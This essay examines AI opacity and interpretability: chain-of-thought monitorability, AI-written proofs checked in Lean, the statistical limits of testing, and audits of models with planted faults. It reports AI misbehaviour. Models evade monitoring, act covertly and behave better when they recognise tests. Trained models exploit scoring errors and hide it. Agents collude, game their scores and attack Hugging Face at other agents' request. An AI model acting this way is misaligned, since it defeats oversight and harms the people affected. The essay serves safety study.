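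OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that the model hid reasoning in unrelated text, and in its other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Still, the decline came only nine months after Guan and colleagues found little harm from reinforcement learning. Their result held for the models they tested, and Astra differs from those models in too many ways to say what caused the decline.

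The decline may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, from October 2026, describes additional training that encourages models to keep information about their output in the chain of thought, without specifying what a monitor will look for. This training substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. It also improved monitorability on three sets of safety tests in models they had not altered in this way. Nobody has yet reported using it on a model like Astra.

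Unusual designs do not always make reasoning harder to read. Google's DiffusionGemma fills in a block of text at a time instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* found it about as easy to monitor as ordinary Gemma, which may be because it still writes the blocks in order. OpenAI has published data and code for many of its tests and added scores for older models such as o3 and GPT-5, so outsiders can follow the trend if other companies report the same measurements.

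### Programs written by opaque systems

If people can read what an opaque system produces, they may not need to understand the system. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, announced in 2023, uses a language model to propose short programs and an automatic scorer to keep the better ones. It found new constructions for the cap set problem, in which each point has several coordinates with three possible values each, and the goal is to choose as many points as possible with no three in a line. DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve applies a similar method to larger programs.

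This is search in Flint's sense, so nothing guarantees that the winning program will have clean parts or come with an explanation. But a person can often work through a short program, predict its output and see what changing a line would do. Once the search has found such a program, people can run it without the language model. They can understand it, and it performs as well on that task as the opaque system because it is the solution that system found.

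The approach works only if a short program can do the task well and a scorer can recognise success. Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compression suggests that no short program will recognise photographs. A language model could write a very long program instead, but people might be unable to understand it.

A readable program can also work for reasons its readers don't know. Someone might understand every line of a formula that ranks points for a cap set, and be able to calculate its result for any point, without knowing why that ranking gives such a large set.

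### Proofs that are certain but not understood

Mathematicians have a stronger kind of scorer in Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, a reader can be almost certain that the theorem is true, provided the formal statement means what people think it means and the proof adds no hidden assumptions.

People can be certain of a theorem in this way without knowing why it is true. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that any colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue includes three numbers of the same colour that satisfy a² + b² = c². Some colourings of the numbers up to 7,824 avoid this. A computer generated the proof, which took up about 200 terabytes, and a much simpler program checked it. People understand the question and the checker, but such a long list of cases does not show them why the limit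 is 7,825.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) expects that people may soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understands well enough to explain. A database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. A substantial number lack an expert's endorsement, and some submitters say they are not qualified to check the proofs. Tao finds that AI systems often explain trivial steps at length and the new idea only briefly. Their polished writing can also make a proof harder to understand, because the awkward passages in a human proof show readers where the author struggled.

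Avigad likewise argues in *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) that mathematicians want understanding as well as true statements. A mathematician who understands a proof can explain its main idea, adapt it to another problem, and say which assumptions it doesn't need. Lean tests none of these abilities. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh warns that people who rely on AI may lose direct experience of understanding mathematics.

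A written explanation that accompanies a checked proof may not even describe that proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The factorisation can't be right, since it gives −1 at x = 0 and the polynomial gives 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's approval was deserved, but a user who took it as approval of the original argument would have been mistaken.

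Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous proof. In September 2026 the company announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. It published a paper and Lean code. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

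Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code cannot show that the paper's argument is correct, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, though people may still manage to translate a particular paper.

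The mismatch resembles an unfaithful explanation of a neural network. In both cases, a person reads a clear and plausible account, and a test confirms that the result is right, but nobody has shown that the account describes how the tested object works. Unlike a neural network, the Lean code can be read line by line, and every line has an exact meaning.

### When hundreds of proofs arrive at once

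On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that most results took about as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours. If a specialist needed a month to understand each family, all 372 would take 31 person-years. The world's mathematicians could manage that, but they would also need to keep up with later releases.

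Lean covers only part of the collection. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Readers can't be certain of the results that lack a formal proof, and in most cases they don't understand them either. Understanding these results may be the only way to become certain of them.

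Mathematicians at a meeting in London later that month complained that AI laboratories were publishing papers "almost impenetrable to human minds", in the words of Hindustan Times. OpenAI had just announced another proof, that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind particle physics, exists. It kept the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. Publication would make the proof available, but people still need to study the papers already published. OpenAI edited one of the October papers by hand to make it easier to read, and has promised to fund workshops on the major results.

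If those workshops succeed, mathematicians will understand the proofs but still know very little about the model that wrote them. OpenAI published summaries of its reasoning for only ten of the 372 families, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the company did not publish the prompts. Even a complete record might be too long to be of much use. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that some ten thousand AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes proof for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing 130 billion tokens. At three words for every four tokens and 250 words a minute, reading all of it would take about 3,250 person-years.

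A team of 1,000 could read that in a little over three years. They would then know what the agents wrote, and perhaps how the main idea emerged. They still would not know how the weights produced those messages, or what the same model would do on a different task without a Lean checker to verify the result.

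## The argument that opacity is a safety hazard

People can accept a Lean proof from an opaque model because a computer checks every step. Most of what AI systems do has no such checker, so developers test a system on examples and infer how it will behave in use. People who argue that opacity is dangerous focus on where that inference can fail.

Training rewards a system for its behaviour, and tests before release measure its behaviour in only a sample of the situations it will meet. Two systems that work differently inside can behave identically in training and testing but differently in use. Unless developers understand how their system works, they can't tell which of the two they have built.

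The small model that closed Python brackets in Gao and colleagues' experiment is a harmless example. Its shortcut gives the same answers as real counting on short lists, so a developer who tested only those would have had no reason to suspect it. If a sound system and a faulty one would both pass a test, passing it doesn't help the developer tell which one they have.

This argument shows that a system could have a fault its developers don't know about, but not that it does. How much opacity matters depends on how often training produces systems that pass their tests but fail later, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

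### From decision trees to superintelligence

The worry is much older than language models. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2013, quotes the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who argued in 1977 that programs should be "intelligible and explicit" if people want to keep control of them. It also quotes Nusser, who wrote in 2009 that engineers in safety-related fields distrust even very accurate neural networks because nobody can prove that the networks will perform well on every possible combination of inputs.

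Muehlhauser summarised what he called a common view, that testing gives some confidence in any system, but people who can also inspect the system have further ways to check it. He wrote that 200 logical rules may be easy to follow, but he did not know whether 100,000 would be any clearer than a statistical model with 100,000 parts. He also asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the software people use to inspect it.

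Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Muehlhauser quotes, imagined a bank whose mortgage model is not given an applicant's race but still turns down black applicants who are as well qualified as the white applicants it accepts. They wrote that finding out why may be almost impossible if the model is a complicated neural network, whereas an auditor examining a decision tree might discover that it penalises people who used to live in poor neighbourhoods. They thought nobody could check in advance how an AI with general abilities would behave in every setting, so engineers would have to verify what it was trying to do.

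Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this part of a larger case in their 2025 book, which argues that training gives an AI goals its developers did not choose. They compare training to evolution. A taste for sweetness led human ancestors to energy-rich foods, which helped them survive and have children. People kept the taste and later invented sweeteners without energy. Nobody watching early humans eat fruit could have told whether they wanted the energy or the taste.

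The comparison shows that such a split can happen, but gives little evidence of how often. Developers can at least try to look inside their systems and correct them partway through, which evolution could not do. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers have explained some small faults. For example, language models sometimes rank 9.11 above 9.9 because they treat the numbers as dates. But nobody knows exactly why models have occasionally threatened reporters.

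### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, and the tests are a random sample of the situations it will meet. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

which is 5% when p is about 0.03%. With any higher failure rate, a clean record would be less likely than that. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.03%. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

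| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The system may have no faults, but the tests can't establish that. Whether 300,000 failures matter depends on what each failure causes. A company can tolerate that many bad restaurant recommendations, but not one failure that shuts down a power grid.

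Testers do miss rare faults. In 1994 Intel's Pentium chip was found to divide some numbers incorrectly. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one in nine billion random divisions, so a tester would need to try about 27 billion for a 95% chance of seeing one mistake. Muehlhauser puts the cost to Intel at $500 million and notes that chip makers now use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. They can do this because they have a readable design to reason about.

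The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests. Suppose 1% of uses are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the system fails on every one. That makes ten million failures in a billion uses, and no number of extra tests of the familiar kinds would reveal them. Daniel Filan, who proposed turning networks into something like readable programs, gave this as his reason for wanting to understand them. Developers don't know in advance what a system will encounter, and they want grounds to believe that it will behave well even in situations they can't simulate.

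### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network did best. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the patient who died as higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

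Another of the models consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the rule matched the records, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk.

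Testing the neural network on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed this, because asthma patients there had received the same care and the records would still have shown asthma as protective. The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they worried that it had learned similar patterns nobody had noticed. They decided not to use it on patients and chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy.

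In 2015, Rich Caruana and his colleagues described the case and presented an additive model of pneumonia risk that was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with. Doctors could see the asthma effect in the model and remove it. For this task, the loss of accuracy that the researchers had accepted in the 1990s turned out to be avoidable.

Once somebody suspected a problem with asthma, they could also have tested the neural network for it by changing that entry in a patient's record and seeing whether the prediction changed. The readable model was useful because reading it gave people a reason to suspect the problem. This worked partly because the rule used a word every doctor knows. A fault in a language model may involve thousands of features, few of which have familiar names.

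### Models that recognise tests

A test is also a poor guide to later behaviour if the system can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions checks for years because their software detected the test conditions and reduced pollution only then. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road.

Language models now recognise many tests as tests, although nobody programmed them to. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, published a joint study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of principles against such behaviour before acting. OpenAI reports that the share of tests with covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7%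 to 0.3% for o4-mini.

Both organisations warn against taking these figures at face value. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) notes that models are getting better at recognising when their alignment is being tested. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers showed that this recognition itself lowers the rate of covert actions, so some of the improvement may appear only when models recognise a test.

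Suppose a model recognises 90% of the tests it is given and never acts covertly in those. If testers measure covert actions in 0.4% of all tests, the rate in the tests it doesn't recognise is 4%. Users would then see covert actions ten times as often as the testers did, provided nothing in ordinary use looks like a test to the model. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.4% figure more precise, but it would still understate the rate in ordinary use.

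More realistic tests would help, as road measurements did with the cars. Understanding the network would also help, because if people could see which parts respond to signs of a test, and what those parts affect, they could predict how the model would behave when those signs were absent.

### Searching a model for a planted fault

Researchers can measure how much it helps to have access to a model's internals by planting a fault in the model and asking others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in the program that scored its answers, and not to admit doing so. The program supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

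Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. This fits the claim that looking inside a model helps, but four teams is a very small sample, and the experiment doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. The data included documents describing the scoring program's errors, so a team could learn a great deal by searching the data.

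In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of one language model, and trained the models not to confess. Another language model then investigated them. It could always chat with its target, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if one of them was right.

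With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the target's internals. It used a helper model to write many pieces of text for the target to continue, and the continuations often revealed the behaviour.

Tools that read or changed the target's internal activity helped less. On the models that were easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the most thorough training against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. A sparse autoencoder helped with one model that had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The investigator found the bias in 8 of 16 attempts with the autoencoder and in 1 of 16 without it, but two tools that only produced text reached 15 of 16.

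Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to use good evidence. In another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator, or a human expert, might do better with the same tools. The study therefore measures what current tools add for one fairly small model, and provides little evidence about what actually understanding the target would add.

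Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma model, for example, gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts to describe a short program that picks random numbers. When the researchers renamed the program's two settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts. It had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

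The researchers collected many such cases, then asked a language model to predict whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Sometimes the model saw only the conversation, and sometimes it could also use one of three tools that describe a network's internal activity in words or named features. None of the tools improved its predictions, and this held for predictors from three companies.

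The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted faults are easier to find because they stand out. If a model's activity keeps referring to a word that appears nowhere in the conversation, that word is probably the planted secret. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt with everything else, so it doesn't stand out.

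The test excluded tools that change a network's activity, because using one would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to foresee. It also did not cover circuits, which might show causes better. Still, developers already use tools like the ones tested on questions that nobody can check by editing a prompt, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so. The tools' poor results on questions that can be checked are a reason to trust them less on these.

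### What the Hugging Face investigation could find out about motives

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve breaking into software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI let outside investigators examine what had happened, and their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI systems.

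Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. AI analysts listed every reason they could find in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the tasks, or access to it | 97 |
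| Task solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many of the agents had tasks impossible to solve as intended, and they hoped to get a passing score by other means. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that concluded it was allowed. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

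These are the reasons the agents wrote down, as classified by copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not have time to check the classifications closely. The copies tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that they had misled its investigators. The investigators also could not question the model behind the other 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it after the incident.

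The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many joined in. That explanation and the desire for a passing score both fit the transcripts, but they lead to different predictions. An agent that mainly wants a good score may behave well on tasks where cheating is impossible, while one that treats other agents' requests as instructions may misbehave on any task when another agent asks it to. Because the agents' reasoning was readable, outsiders learned in six days what the agents were trying to get, but not which of these dispositions training had produced.

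### Whether a good record is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on treatments that nobody can explain. He thought patients need careful evidence that a treatment works, rather than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. In 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point by asking whether an AI surgeon that can't explain itself should be illegal if it cures 90% of cancer patients and a human surgeon cures 80%.

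This argument is strong for surgery. If each surgeon treated 200 patients, a difference of ten percentage points between their results would be nearly three times the typical sampling error, so a hospital could soon establish which surgeon was better. The patients in the trial would resemble later ones. Each failure would harm one person, and the hospital could stop at any time.

A good record is much harder to establish when failures are rare and very large. Nobody can run three billion trials of handing an AI system control of something important, and one failure may outweigh the good done by all the earlier successes. London's standard is still the right one, but such a system can't meet it by testing alone.

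Aspirin also shows the limits of both approaches. Around 1980, researchers compared children who had taken aspirin with children who had not, and linked the drug to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. Decades of successful use had not revealed the danger. Scientists knew by then how aspirin relieves pain, but this partial understanding of the drug had not revealed the danger either.

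Another objection is that human brains are opaque too. Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist, defended black boxes in *Science* in 2019 partly because people trust one another's judgement without knowing how a brain produces it. She mainly defended using them where a wrong answer does little harm, where an opaque method gives the best results, or where it gives researchers ideas to follow up. Muehlhauser agrees that the brain is mostly a black box, although anyone can predict that a person will duck if somebody swings a bat at their head.

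People have had thousands of years of experience with minds like their own, and they still don't rely on trust alone. Courts punish fraud, and banks require two signatures for large payments. The second signature helps partly because people differ, so the second signer will probably not share the first one's dishonesty. Copies of one AI model have the same weights and therefore the same faults. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the Hugging Face attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it, so asking a second copy to approve the first one's plan would have been a poor safeguard.

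### Whether understanding brings safety

Understanding how an AI was made may not make it safe. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Cole Wyeth argues that if an elegant learning algorithm turns into something nobody can read, its builders may have gained nothing from its initial simplicity. He also doubts that simple code makes it easier to determine what a system will pursue. Predicting the next token is a clear goal, but it does not settle what a trained language model will do as an agent.

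This objection is weaker against full understanding, which covers the trained system as well as the algorithm that produced it. A reader of Wyeth's post objects that even then, being well understood "just means you know how the AI will kill you". But people who know that a system is dangerous can leave it switched off, and understanding makes them safer only if they are willing to do so. Wyeth expects deeper understanding to help because designers could choose a system's goals more wisely.

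Another reader of the post warns that people who understand an AI system will find it much easier to improve. If so, research meant to make AI safer could bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Rudin's work on manhole fires is a small example, since engineers who could read her models helped make the predictions more accurate. In the post, Muehlhauser recommends investing disproportionately in transparent methods, but that reduces the danger only if those methods improve safety faster than they improve capability.

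How serious this is depends on how useful understanding is to developers. The person who questioned Filan about his plan suspected that few people had pursued this kind of understanding because it had hardly helped anyone build useful networks. If so, it would not speed up capabilities much, but companies would also have little commercial reason to pay for it. If it does help them build better systems, they will pay for it without prompting from people worried about safety, and the speed-up is a real drawback.

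### Whether partial understanding would do

Partial understanding is enough to find some faults. One readable rule exposed the problem with asthma, and one circuit explained why a model closed too few brackets. Showing that a system has no dangerous fault is much harder, because one could be in any part that nobody has explained.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 10% chance of containing one dangerous fault, that the fault is equally likely to be in any part, and that experts always notice a fault in a part they understand. If they understand 90% of the parts and find no fault, the chance that there is one falls to about 1.1%. But if the parts that are hardest to explain are also the most likely to contain a fault, so that half of all such faults lie in the 10% the experts don't understand, the chance falls only to 5.3%. In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's best case, 15%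 of the weights had a reliable rule. If experts understood only that share of the parts, and the fault was again equally likely to be in any part of the system, finding nothing would lower the chance to 8.6%.

Different kinds of partial understanding also reveal different faults. Filan's questioner asked him to imagine a person and a simple chess program explaining their moves. The person says she moved her queen forward to prepare an attack with her bishop. The program reports it compared 918,912 sequences of moves and chose the one with the smallest possible loss. Filan thought the person's answer would better reveal mistakes about chess, while the program's would better reveal a flaw in its method, such as not looking far enough ahead.

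Filan's questioner cared most about deception, and expected it to arise when an unusual input makes a system behave strangely. He therefore preferred tools that explain one output at a time and might catch deception as it happens. This approach needs far less understanding than Filan wanted, but somebody has to be watching at the right moment, and the tools have to work on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues' results are discouraging on the last point.

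Partial understanding can give much stronger assurance if the system's design confines the danger to the part that people understand. Engineers who use formal verification rarely apply it to everything. For IBM's transaction software CICS, for example, they applied formal methods to about a tenth of the system. A railway can similarly let an opaque program plan its timetable if a small, verified controller stops any two trains from occupying the same stretch of track at once. The planner may still cause delays, but the controller will prevent such collisions whatever the planner does.

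This requires a precise description of what must not happen. For trains, that is easy: two trains must not be on the same stretch of track. Nobody has a comparable definition of harm for an agent that writes software and sends messages, and a simple controller can't tell a harmful message from a useful one. An opaque model might be able to, but then people would be relying on a controller they don't understand either.
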